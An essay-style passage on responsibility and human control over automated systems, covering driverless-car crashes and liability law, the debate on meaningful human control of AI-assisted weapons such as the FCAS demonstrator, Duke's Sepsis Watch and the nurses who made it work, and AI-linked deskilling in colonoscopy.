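Google's designers decided they could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control back to a driver in difficult moments, so they aimed for cars that would not need to. Without a driver, the person most likely to be blamed is gone, but others can be blamed instead. Elish notes that Google attributed all but one of its test cars' accidents between 2015 and 2017 to human drivers, and that a surprising number were rear-end collisions. Similarly, the NTSB found that other vehicles had hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 of 37 incidents. The driver behind is usually legally at fault. Elish suggests that the cars may also have driven in ways that people behind them did not expect, though neither set of figures shows how often.

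Driverless taxi companies also employ remote assistants, who guide a car when it is stuck or its software can't resolve a situation, typically without steering it. They see the street only through the car's cameras and may have to respond quickly, so they could easily be the next people blamed for a crash they had little control over.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government planned to implement fully in 2027, tries to settle responsibility beforehand. It makes an authorised company responsible for how an approved car drives itself, and gives the person in the driver's seat immunity from prosecution for that driving. If nobody aboard could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in 2023 that people who drive a car remotely should be responsible for their own driving but not for a lost connection or faulty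 equipment. In the United States, the rules vary by state. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

### Matching responsibility to control

Elish mainly suggests rethinking certification so that it covers how people and machines work together. A certifier of Uber's car might have asked how often an operator working alone looks away and how much warning the car gives. She also cites Jerome Lederer, a leading accident investigator, who in 1974 wanted to replace the category of "pilot error" with more specific ones, such as error induced by an aircraft's design.

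The Board recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and that the state have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. By then, Uber had put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the person driving looks away for several seconds. These measures give the operator more real control and make it fairer to blame someone who ignores the chime.

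An objection to this is that if everyone is partly responsible, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands" in 1996. Her example was the Therac-25, the case in which Elish finds that blame did not fall on the operator. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell which of them should answer for it. Nelson Faria Marinho, whose son died on Flight 447, has a similar complaint about the 2026 convictions. He wants prison sentences for the executives of the time, but the case concerned only the companies, and the court fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros, according to WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

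The objection is strongest against dividing blame after an accident, when each party can point to the others, and weaker against duties accepted beforehand, as in the British Act. Uber could have appointed a manager with real power to stop testing, who would have had to justify removing the second operator. At the time of the crash, however, Uber's head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager. A senior manager who must keep the cars running while deciding whether they are safe to run could become a crumple zone too.

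## The European combat air system and human control over weapons

Uber's operator was in the car to stop it from hurting anyone, but the operator of an AI-assisted weapon may have to approve an attack that software recommends. Since 2013, campaigners have argued that it is not enough for a person just to press the button. They demand *meaningful human control*, meaning that human involvement must be informed and effective.

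### Where the demand came from

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on the regulation of weapons. The idea starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. By the second premise, a person could be in the loop for every shot and still lack meaningful control.

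In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz writes that later definitions usually require the operator to make a conscious decision based on adequate information about the target, the weapon and the setting. They also usually require a predictable and well-tested weapon, a trained operator and time to intervene. She reports a consensus among governments that people should keep a "meaningful or appropriate" level of control, but finds it unclear what that would mean for any particular system.

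Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The topic has been on their agenda since 2013. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

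The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year.

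The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. Three days earlier, it had urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). It wants them to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Inspectors could more easily check compliance with a rule about what a weapon may target than with a rule about how aware its operator must be.

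### A fighter jet that two governments cancelled

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) shows what a weapons project can do when it takes the demand for human control seriously. Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the project in 2017, and Spain and Belgium later joined. It consisted of a new fighter jet, drones that would carry sensors or weapons, and a "combat cloud" linking them all. Software in the cloud was to help crews observe, orient, decide and act faster than an opponent. The partners hoped to bring the system into service around 2040.

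Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed in June 2026 to scrap the joint fighter jet, a project that Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, says would cost 100 billion euros. The manufacturers, Dassault and Airbus, had fought over control of the work. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* explains that France also needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not. Germany expects to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to join a British, Italian and Japanese programme or back one led by Airbus, according to AviationPros' *Germany's Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026).

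Plans for the combat cloud have continued after the failure of the jet project. Macron said in July that cooperation would go on for "everything else" (Boursorama, *Berlin et Paris resserrent les rangs après l'échec du Scaf*, 2026), and Merz promised to develop the cloud further "in a different format" (Fakti, *Merz*). The planners had put the decision-support software in the cloud, so how a person could control that software remains an open question whichever aircraft Germany buys.

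### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

In 2019 Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, founded a working group on the responsible use of technology in FCAS. Its members came from the German defence and foreign ministries, universities, think tanks and churches. As of 2024 it was the project's only standing forum for ethics, and it was still entirely German.

The group considered a high degree of automation unavoidable because a slower system would be useless against fast opponents. It also believed that Europe could build a highly automated system and keep it under the control of an "informed, aware, and accountable human operator" if the operator had suitable means of control. The Ethical AI Demonstrator was an attempt to show what those means might be. It simulates missions, in consultation with the German armed forces, to find out which designs help operators reach "balanced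 and conscious decisions".

In one scenario, the operator has to use drones to eliminate enemy air defences. The software picks out two vehicles in an aerial view on the screen. It labels one, with 83 per cent probability, as an SA-22 Greyhound, a Russian air-defence vehicle also known as the Pantsir-S1. Red squares mark its "cannon" and "radar" in an enlarged image. Green ticks appear beside abbreviations for the rules of engagement and signals intelligence, and the operator can click buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate". The designers wanted the operator to understand why the software had selected the vehicle as well as to confirm the selection.

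This design gives the operator a much better chance to intervene than Uber's operator had, who was warned a fifth of a second before the crash. But in 2024 Jens Hälterlein and Jutta Weber, two German scholars of technology, concluded that it does not give the operator meaningful control. Their reasoning starts from an older argument about what it means to act autonomously.

### From the photocopier to the assemblage

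In the early 1980s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed pairs of people using a large photocopier for the first time. The copier's help system guessed what they were trying to do and displayed instructions. The users talked to each other, pointed and changed their minds. Suchman wrote that the machine was following them "through a very small keyhole", since it registered only a few things, such as which buttons they pressed and whether a document was in place.

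This caused problems that neither the users nor the machine could easily detect. If the same instruction appeared twice, users might think they should go on to the next page, when it had reappeared because their first attempt had failed. They looked for an intention behind the display, as they would with a person's remarks. Suchman concluded that people work out what to do as they go along, using whatever the situation offers, including the copier's responses, whereas the designers of the help system had assumed that people act by carrying out a plan in their heads.

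In 2016 Suchman and Weber applied this approach to weapons. They argued that autonomy belongs to a *human-machine assemblage* (people, machines, data and rules working together, treated as the unit that acts) rather than to a person or machine alone. Calling a drone autonomous because it finds a vehicle "by itself" obscures its dependence on the engineers who chose its training images, the staff who maintain it and update its software, and the officers who defined what counts as a target.

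The argument also applies to the human. The demonstrator's operator decides whether to attack two vehicles, but the software picked them out using labels that someone else devised. Campaigners for human control usually imagine a person who could decide independently if the machine allowed it. Suchman and Weber think that both "autonomous weapon" and "meaningful human control" depend on this picture of separate actors, which is the first of the five claims in the premise of human control.

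They do not treat people and machines as equals. People can improvise and find workarounds, but a machine can respond only within the framework its programmers gave it. An assemblage of people and machines is therefore unequal, and an analyst has to examine each one to see who or what can influence the outcome.

### Speed against checking

Hälterlein and Weber's main objection to the demonstrator is practical. Its buttons let the operator examine each recommendation, but doing so takes time, which automation was meant to save. An operator who skips these checks has to trust the software.

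The conflict can be large. In an invented example, a crew without the software needs 60 seconds to find and identify each vehicle, so 20 vehicles take 20 minutes. The software finds all 20 almost instantly, and an operator who only confirms each one in 5 seconds finishes in 1 minute 40 seconds. A proper check, using the enlarged image and the intelligence reports, adds 45 seconds per vehicle. Checking all 20 this way takes 16 minutes 40 seconds, so most of the time saved is lost.

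The operator could check only the 5 vehicles with the lowest probabilities and finish in under five and a half minutes, or four operators could split all the checks and finish in just over four minutes. So speed and control are not as incompatible as Hälterlein and Weber suggest. But checking selectively is safe only if the software is rarely wrong when it assigns a high probability. More operators cost money, and according to research Hälterlein and Weber cite, automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

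The working group could also reply that it never promised maximum speed, and that a system that takes four minutes is still much faster than a crew that takes 20. But the group justified automation by the need to keep up with faster opponents. If an opponent needs two minutes, a commander will be tempted to drop the checks, and nothing on the screen would prevent that.

### What the red squares explain

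Hälterlein and Weber then argue that the squares around the cannon and the radar do not show an operator how the software identified these shapes, or how it concluded that they belong to an SA-22 and not to some other military vehicle. They argue that a real explanation would have to cover the data and the processing. Few military operators could follow such an explanation, and where the software uses neural networks, which learn their own patterns from examples, even experts cannot follow it in detail.

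This sets the standard rather high. An operator who knows Russian vehicles can look inside the red square and judge whether it contains a radar without knowing how the software found it. The operator would be checking the identification rather than the software, and people often check each other's claims in the same way.

Schwarz illustrates how alien machine reasoning is with an example that also supports this reply. A neural network distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because its training photographs mostly showed wolves in snow. The researchers had deliberately chosen the photographs to produce this flaw. When they showed people which parts of a picture the network had used, most of them noticed the snow, so even a crude explanation can help people find a simple error.

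The red squares would not expose every mistake. A good decoy has parts that look like a cannon and a radar, and the squares would mark both. The operator also needs a clear enough image and the skill to judge it, and Bainbridge warned that such skill fades in people who mostly confirm what a machine has found. The squares can therefore help an expert who has time to look exercise control, but they may only make the label more convincing to anyone else.

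### Who sets the threshold?

If the figure of 83 per cent is well calibrated, about 17 of every 100 vehicles with that label will be something else. If it is badly calibrated, the number could be much higher, and the operator cannot tell from the screen how reliable the figure is. Hälterlein and Weber worry that such a precise figure seems objective and makes people less likely to question it.

The scenario also contains only two vehicles. On a busy street, the software would have to leave most vehicles unmarked, or the operator would see too many labels to use. Someone must therefore choose the probability below which the software does not highlight a vehicle. In another invented example, a town contains 100 vehicles, of which 10 are enemy air-defence systems.

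| Threshold | Enemy systems highlighted | Other vehicles highlighted | Enemy systems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 75 per cent | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 27 | 0 |

At the low threshold, 27 of the 37 highlighted vehicles are lorries, buses or friendly forces, and an operator who trusts the software may attack them. At the high threshold, the operator sees almost no false targets but may send aircraft within range of five unnoticed enemy systems. An equally careful operator will therefore make different mistakes depending on which threshold someone else chose.

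A planner can give reasons for the choice of threshold, so Hälterlein and Weber are not quite right to call it arbitrary. Suppose the operator follows every highlight, and the planner counts a wrongful attack as five times as bad as a missed enemy system. The 90 per cent threshold then does the least harm, with a score of 10, against 32 for the 75 per cent threshold and 135 for the low one. If the planner instead counts a miss as ten times as bad as a wrongful attack, the 75 per cent threshold does the least harm, with a score of 26, against 27 for the low threshold and 51 for the 90 per cent one.

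Deciding how many bystanders to risk for the sake of a pilot is a moral decision, perhaps the most important one in the whole process. Once somebody has made it, the arithmetic is routine. This happens before the operator sits down, and the screen as Hälterlein and Weber describe it does not show the operator the threshold or who chose it. Their criticism is stronger in this form, because the problem is that the "accountable human operator" has no part in setting the threshold, more than that the threshold has no basis.

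### Moral control at machine speed

Schwarz also asks more generally whether anyone can make a moral decision, as distinct from a correct one, as part of such a system. She argues that a person making a moral decision must see themselves as responsible, know enough to foresee what may happen, and make the decision their own, free of undue influence. She thinks AI-assisted weapons undermine each of these conditions, through limits on how people think, what they can know and how much time they have.

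People have a quick, automatic way of reasoning for routine matters and a slow, deliberate one for hard cases. Quick reasoning plays down doubt and ignores missing evidence, and people tend to rely on it instead of deliberating when they work with a fast computer. Schwarz again draws on Suchman to argue that people who read intentions into an opaque machine easily come to treat it as the expert and themselves as the novice.

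If a commander ordered an attack that seemed to single out dark-skinned people, a subordinate who knew the commander's record and prejudices might have grounds to object. An operator has no comparable knowledge of a piece of software, and frequent updates may change how it behaves just as operators have begun to understand it.

Time also limits human control. Ship defences such as Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles, finish their task within seconds. Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that with a machine faster than ourselves "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". She adds that targeting software hurries people even when no missile is coming, because a list of recommended targets prompts them to act on it.

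Her point about seconds is hard to dispute for an operator who must approve each shot. It matters less for an officer who decides hours earlier, with time to think, whether a ship may switch its defences to automatic in waters where airliners fly. An attack on a parked air-defence vehicle may also leave more time than defence against a missile. So machine speed does not rule out moral control everywhere, though it moves the decision to people who cannot yet see the particular target.

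Schwarz is "doubtful" that people can maintain the control a moral decision requires, but she wants to keep meaningful human control as a legal concept because she thinks it secures a minimum of human involvement and helps to resist the idea that full autonomy is inevitable. Separating the legal concept from the moral question is sensible but carries a risk. If a treaty requires meaningful control and a screen like the demonstrator's is enough to comply, the treaty will permit weapons that the requirement was supposed to restrain.

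### Tracking and tracing

The best reply to these critics accepts much of their argument. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, and neither requires an operator to direct the machine from outside.

The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the people and the result. If there is a good reason not to attack, the system should behave differently because of it. The *tracing* condition requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and its possible effects, and to recognize that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

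Both conditions adapt an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which Schwarz also uses. She applies it to the human in the system and finds that this person usually falls short. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the whole system, including its people, so a system with a harried operator can still meet it if the rest of the design compensates.

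Researchers could test the demonstrator for tracking with ten pairs of scenes showing the same SA-22. In one scene of each pair, a school bus has stopped close enough to the SA-22 to rule out an attack. If crews using the software attack in all ten scenes without the bus and in nine of the ten with it, the system barely responds to the most important reason against attacking. If they attack in all ten without the bus and in none with it, the system tracks that reason well. The researchers could repeat the test with an SA-22 that is wrecked or whose crew is surrendering. The features shown on the screen give some cause for concern. The cannon and radar are reasons to think that the vehicle is an enemy system, but none of the reasons against attacking it has its own red square. The tick for the rules of engagement might stand for such reasons, or it might only mean that vehicles of this type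 are permitted targets.

The tracing condition is harder to assess from a screen. The operator knows the mission but probably not the software's weaknesses, while the engineers who know those weaknesses don't know the mission. An officer could still satisfy the condition by studying how often the software fails in towns, in bad weather and against decoys, and by accepting responsibility for using it. The officer wouldn't have to follow every calculation in a neural network, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug responsibly without following its chemistry. This answers Hälterlein and Weber's claim that real control seems unfeasible even at a slower pace. The officer's knowledge would have to come from testing and training, so the working group was wrong if it expected a better screen to provide control.

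The two conditions do not specify which moral reasons are relevant, and an army and the people it bombs may disagree about this. A weapon that chose its own targets without an operator could in principle pass the tracking test, and many who demand meaningful human control would say this refutes the test. Other philosophers object that a machine cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons even when its behaviour matches them.

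### Which human, and control over what?

People use the phrase "meaningful human control" for different things, and the philosopher Scott Robbins distinguishes the possible meanings of each word. "Meaningful" can describe the control, the human (who may need particular skills), or the matters that people should keep under their own control. The "human" may be the designer, the operator, the person affected or the government. The "control" may be over the training data, the inputs, the outputs, or where people use the system. Robbins thinks the debate on weapons has dealt mainly with one combination, an operator's control over a system's outputs.

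The demonstrator fits that description, but Robbins's other combinations include forms of control that the description leaves out. The demonstrator's designers decide which images the software learns from. Robbins holds that designers also exercise control when they refuse a project, as Google employees tried to do when they protested against their company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in drone footage. Governments can also forbid a use.

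The people who might be hit have the least control. Robbins, who cycles, likes to make eye contact with a driver before he crosses in front of a car, and notes that he can't do this with a self-driving car. A soldier who wants to surrender to an autonomous weapon has a similar problem. The laws of war protect anyone who clearly surrenders, but someone has to see the surrender, and software that detects cannons and radars may not detect raised hands.

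Robbins also recommends "enveloping", or confining a system to conditions its makers understand. Article 36 has similarly demanded that users of weapons control the location, the duration and the kind of target. A commander might allow the software to search one stretch of open desert for one type of vehicle, for one hour. These limits would remove the busy street, most of the bystanders and much of the need for a threshold. They would also make the system less useful to an air force that expects to fight over towns, so governments would probably have to impose them by agreement.

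### Who answers for a death?

If a whole assemblage acts, the critics face Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because no single person seems responsible for the result. Suppose the vehicle labelled at 83 per cent was a lorry with a crane, and the attack killed its driver. The engineers had trained the system on few pictures of crane lorries, a planner had set the threshold, a commander had allowed five seconds per target, and the operator had clicked "confirm". A defence ministry might use the theory of assemblages to avoid blaming any of them.

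Hälterlein and Weber write that it would be inappropriate to hold operators "fully responsible" for such errors. They candidly call it an open question how to think about responsibility without giving up the insight that people act as part of a network. But they don't tell the driver's family who should be held responsible.

Schwarz answers more firmly that although machines shape what people do, only people can feel pity, show mercy or take responsibility, so the task of acting morally "must fall fully to the human". This is consistent with her view that agency is spread across people and machines if contributing to a death is different from answering for it. The software and the engineers both contributed to the driver's death, but only the engineers can be asked why. The difficulty for Schwarz is that she also argues that such weapons deprive people of the conditions they need to carry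 this responsibility.

The natural conclusion is that armies should not use a weapon if nobody could properly answer for what it does. Suchman argued along these lines at a 2016 expert meeting in the UN talks, saying that lawful attacks require an understanding of the situation that programmers cannot write into code. This preventive position is coherent and explains why people who doubt that control is possible can still campaign for it, but it offers little help after a death caused by a weapon that an army already has.

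Tracing has an advantage in those cases because investigators look for a person who understood the system and had accepted responsibility for it before the attack. If there was no such person, whoever put the weapon into use without one bears some responsibility. Under international law, a state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual was at fault. The state may therefore owe compensation, although that doesn't settle who made the wrong decision.

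Describing the assemblage can help to settle who is responsible. In the crane lorry case, an investigator who traces the whole arrangement will find four decisions instead of just the operator's click. But this is possible only if the air force recorded who chose the threshold, who allowed five seconds per target and what the tests had shown. Without those records, the click may be the only human act that anyone can prove, and the operator becomes the moral crumple zone.

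## A hospital sepsis warning system and the nurses who made it work

In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched Sepsis Watch, an AI system to predict which emergency patients were developing sepsis. People mostly considered it a success. Madeleine Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", studied it with Elizabeth Anne Watkins, and they found that it depended heavily on a small team of nurses.

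Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). Doctors can treat it, but early symptoms such as fever and confusion have many other causes. Duke Health quotes a physician on the development team as saying that sepsis also has no clear time of onset and no single diagnostic marker.

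### From the screen to the bedside

Duke had tried automatic warnings before, but they overwhelmed staff with alarms and did not improve patients' outcomes. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that for Sepsis Watch, the hospital therefore designed the staff's work along with the software. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting work by students and trainees.

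The developers trained a neural network on the records of about 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour it used each patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, test results and medicines to estimate the patient's chance of meeting the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checked every five minutes whether any patient already met that definition. The network's estimates came without explanations. Duke's clinical leaders accepted this because sepsis treatment is largely the same whatever the cause, and they cared more about how many alerts would be correct.

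An alert reached the patient in five steps:

1. A tablet showed each emergency patient as a coloured card. Black meant that the patient met the definition of sepsis, and red meant high risk.
2. A rapid response nurse, whose usual job was to help patients who were deteriorating anywhere in the hospital, read the medical records of the black and red patients.
3. The nurse phoned the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of the patient in the emergency department.
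4. The physician decided whether the patient probably had sepsis.
5. If so, the nurse tracked whether staff took blood cultures, measured lactate and gave antibiotics within three hours, and phoned again if something was missing.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the definition of sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. The nurse knew the tool but did not see the patient and could not decide on treatment, while the physician could see the patient and decide on treatment but knew little about the tool. Neither fits the overseer described in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, who understands the system and can overrule it.

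The system's predictions were also hard to separate from physicians' judgement. According to *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, the definition of sepsis required at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, a sign of organ failure and an order for a blood culture. Physicians decide whether to order the culture, so the network was partly predicting what they would come to suspect. One physician complained that every order for blood cultures brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later.

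### The work of repair

Elish and Watkins studied the system for two years, according to PS News (2023). In the early phase, Elish (2018) drew on about 20 hours of interviews with technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit.

Elish and Watkins' report *Repairing Innovation* (2020) argues that a new technology breaks social arrangements, and that people must repair them before it can work, which they call *repair work*. This doesn't mean putting everything back as it was, according to an essay on the project quoted in McNealy's *Sepsis Watch in Practice* (2020). At Duke, the technology disrupted the hierarchy between doctors and nurses. Nurses who had rarely dealt with the emergency physicians now had to phone them, often while the physicians were busy, and suggest a diagnosis for a patient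 the nurses had never seen.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), by another group at Duke, describes how the nurses managed this. It draws on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians between January and April 2019. Nurses grouped several patients into one call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. They began by asking whether it was a good time, then mentioned something from the patient's record to show that they had read it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they asked how physicians were doing to judge their mood.

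Physicians sometimes asked why the system had flagged a patient who did not look ill. Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, said in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she "wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm". Some physicians also feared being sued if they ignored an alert and the patient turned out to have sepsis. The nurses had to reassure them without seeming to give orders.

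Elish and Watkins describe much of this work as emotional labour, and argue that accounts of innovation overlook it because they credit only the people who invent a technology. Duke's developers did not overlook it entirely. Nurses had helped to design the application, and in the month before the launch the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the departments. But the hospital could plan only some of the work; nobody could write a rule in advance, for example, for recognising that a physician was too tired to listen.

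The nurses generally liked the system and were proud of their new role. The physicians were less enthusiastic. They said it missed some cases, raised false alarms and interrupted them with information they already had, although some also said it made them more alert to sepsis. The nurses sometimes waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call, which used up some of the time the prediction was supposed to gain.

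### How well it worked

Hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had "dramatically improved" the care of patients with sepsis, according to Royer's (2020) *Repairing Innovation*, a summary of Elish and Watkins' report. The published evidence is weaker. Sendak and colleagues give figures only from before the launch, when 51 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department received all three items on time and about 9 per cent died in hospital. A later review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, mistakes some of these pre-launch figures for improvements caused by the system.

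Duke University's public registry entry for its trial, *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, lists the study as completed. The trial's main measure was whether patients received the recommended care on time, which is an uncertain guide to whether more of them survived. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford et al., 2025) reviewed 17 studies and found no good evidence linking compliance with these treatment rules to lower mortality.

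The trial also compared patients before and after the launch, so it cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the phone calls. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether patients benefited mainly because the calls kept physicians thinking about sepsis. A hospital could test this by having nurses call about patients chosen with a simple checklist. If care improved just as much, the neural network would account for little of the benefit.

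Duke extended the system to its two community hospitals in June 2019. The underlying model also performed well in other health systems, which *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes as uncommon for sepsis models.

Sepsis Watch was an early example of a kind of tool that is now common. In May 2026, US regulators cleared a continuous sepsis monitor from Bayesian Health (2026), whose founder, Suchi Saria, developed the technology at Johns Hopkins University. The university reports that the tool cut deaths by nearly 20 per cent. But false alarms are still a problem for a sepsis prediction system that hundreds of American hospitals use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covers about 227,000 hospital stays, found that the difficulty came mainly from the large number of alerts and the small share that were right. Hospitals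 therefore still need someone to do the work that Duke's nurses did.

### From control to working together

Physicians at Duke could reject an alert, since no patient went on the treatment list without a physician's agreement. Someone who starts from the premise of human control would look for this power, but it explains little about why some patients got treatment in time. Timely treatment also depended on whether a nurse had time to read the record, had enough standing for a senior physician to listen, and could reach that physician.

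Elish and Watkins' research suggests asking instead what work, standing and relationships allow people and machines to act well together. This question leads to different remedies. If physicians ignore the alerts, a hospital focused on control might add an override button or explanations, while one focused on repair might let the nurses work some shifts in the emergency department, because several of them thought conversations with physicians would be easier face to face.

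Duke made changes of this second kind. Nurses began calling the patient's bedside nurse directly instead of relying on a charge nurse to pass messages on. Later, they no longer had to phone a physician who had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. These changes did not change the physician's authority.

The old question still matters alongside the new one. A physician who could not dismiss a false alarm would have to give antibiotics to patients who did not need them, however well the staff got along. But the power to dismiss an alarm is useful only if the alarm reaches someone who will take it seriously.

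### Co-agency and what an assessment should ask

In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), the sociologist Cordula Kropp and the child psychiatrist Tobias Renner give a more general account of such arrangements. They use the term *co-agency* for action that people and machines produce jointly, an idea close to that of the human-machine assemblage. Their example is Noah, a boy whose careful handwashing during the COVID-19 pandemic became a compulsion. Noah represents a type of patient, and his case draws on two research projects.

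Noah tries a wristband that measures his heart rate and how well his skin conducts electricity. When his stress rises, it gently signals him to use the techniques he learned in therapy. The wristband affects what Noah does, but its usefulness also depends on his parents, his therapists and the engineers who set its thresholds. If the family used its signals to avoid every stressful situation, his anxiety would probably get worse.

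The case also complicates the contrast between free humans and automatic machines, because Noah's washing has become automatic and the wristband is supposed to help him choose again. A good test of this co-agency is therefore whether he eventually needs the wristband less.

Health authorities use health technology assessment to judge a treatment or device before adopting or paying for it. Kropp and Renner want assessors to ask how people can take responsibility when staff, patients and learning systems act together, and they propose seven guidelines. They do not discuss Sepsis Watch, but each guideline can be turned into a question about it.

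| Guideline | A question about Sepsis Watch |
|---|---|
| Revisability | Can nurses get the system changed when it does not suit their work? |
| Social responsiveness | If the hospital adds similar systems for other illnesses, who will make all the calls? |
| Internal and external coherence | Does it still work in a smaller hospital without the same team of nurses? |
| Multicausality | Does a blood culture order reflect the patient's condition or the physician's caution? |
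| Unintended consequences | Can physicians still recognise sepsis when the system is down? |
| Precaution | What happens if the nurse cannot reach the physician for two hours? |
| Human-centred design | Whose work becomes easier, and whose becomes harder? |

An assessor could answer some of these questions with a test and others only by watching people work. Answering them all would take much longer than answering a question about accuracy, and Kropp and Renner do not explain which should take priority if the answers conflict. A hospital might, for example, have to choose between a system that saves more patients and one that treats its nurses better.

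### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

A 2025 study of colonoscopy has made the question about working without the system more pressing. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Endoscopists measure their performance by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

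In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such software in late 2021. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the software arrived, they used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before the software arrived with the three months after.

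Before, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). A significant difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The endoscopists may have come to rely on the software and searched less well without it. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. The centres were also much busier afterwards, so tiredness or haste may have contributed. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, of which 734 used AI.

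The results with AI are puzzling too, because endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. Perhaps the software made up for only part of the lost skill, or perhaps a change in patients or workload lowered detection in all the examinations. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline would continue or reverse. Researchers could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some endoscopists to use the software and later testing everyone without it.

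Even if the result is only a warning, it matters for the fourth claim in the premise of human control, that control will last as systems improve. People usually doubt this claim because machines may become too capable to control. The colonoscopy study suggests that control could also weaken because people become less capable, even if the machine stays the same.

Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983. Like her, Kropp and Renner want people to keep the ability to work without the machine, as pilots do by practising in simulators. An endoscopy centre could schedule regular days without AI and check whether detection falls.

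It isn't clear that Sepsis Watch had the same effect, because a nurse who asks "are you thinking sepsis?" prompts the physician to think, whereas a mark on a screen may save an endoscopist from searching. But Sandhu and colleagues found that physicians expected the system to be most useful for less experienced doctors. Those doctors are still learning to recognise sepsis, so they might never acquire the skill they would need if the system failed.

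### Objections

Elish and Watkins studied a single, unusual health system. Duke built its own tool, had specialists in both medicine and machine learning, and could spend thousands of hours adapting it to the staff. A small hospital that buys a finished product might have no rapid response nurses to spare. Successful tests elsewhere don't answer this objection, because they show that the model can make good predictions from other hospitals' records, not that staff there would act on those predictions.

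Elish co-wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) and the 2020 account of the launch with the system's developers. This gave her access that an outsider might not have had, but may have made her more sympathetic to the project. Four of the 15 people Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to develop the system.

A more political objection is that praise for repair work can excuse bad tools. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, observe that developers often release digital systems "in a half-baked state" and fix them while people are using them. If nurses quietly make up for every fault, managers may conclude that the product works and buy more of it. It therefore helps to distinguish repair work that even an excellent system needs, such as choosing a good moment to phone, from work that makes up for the product's faults,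 such as sorting through many false alarms, which is unpaid product development.

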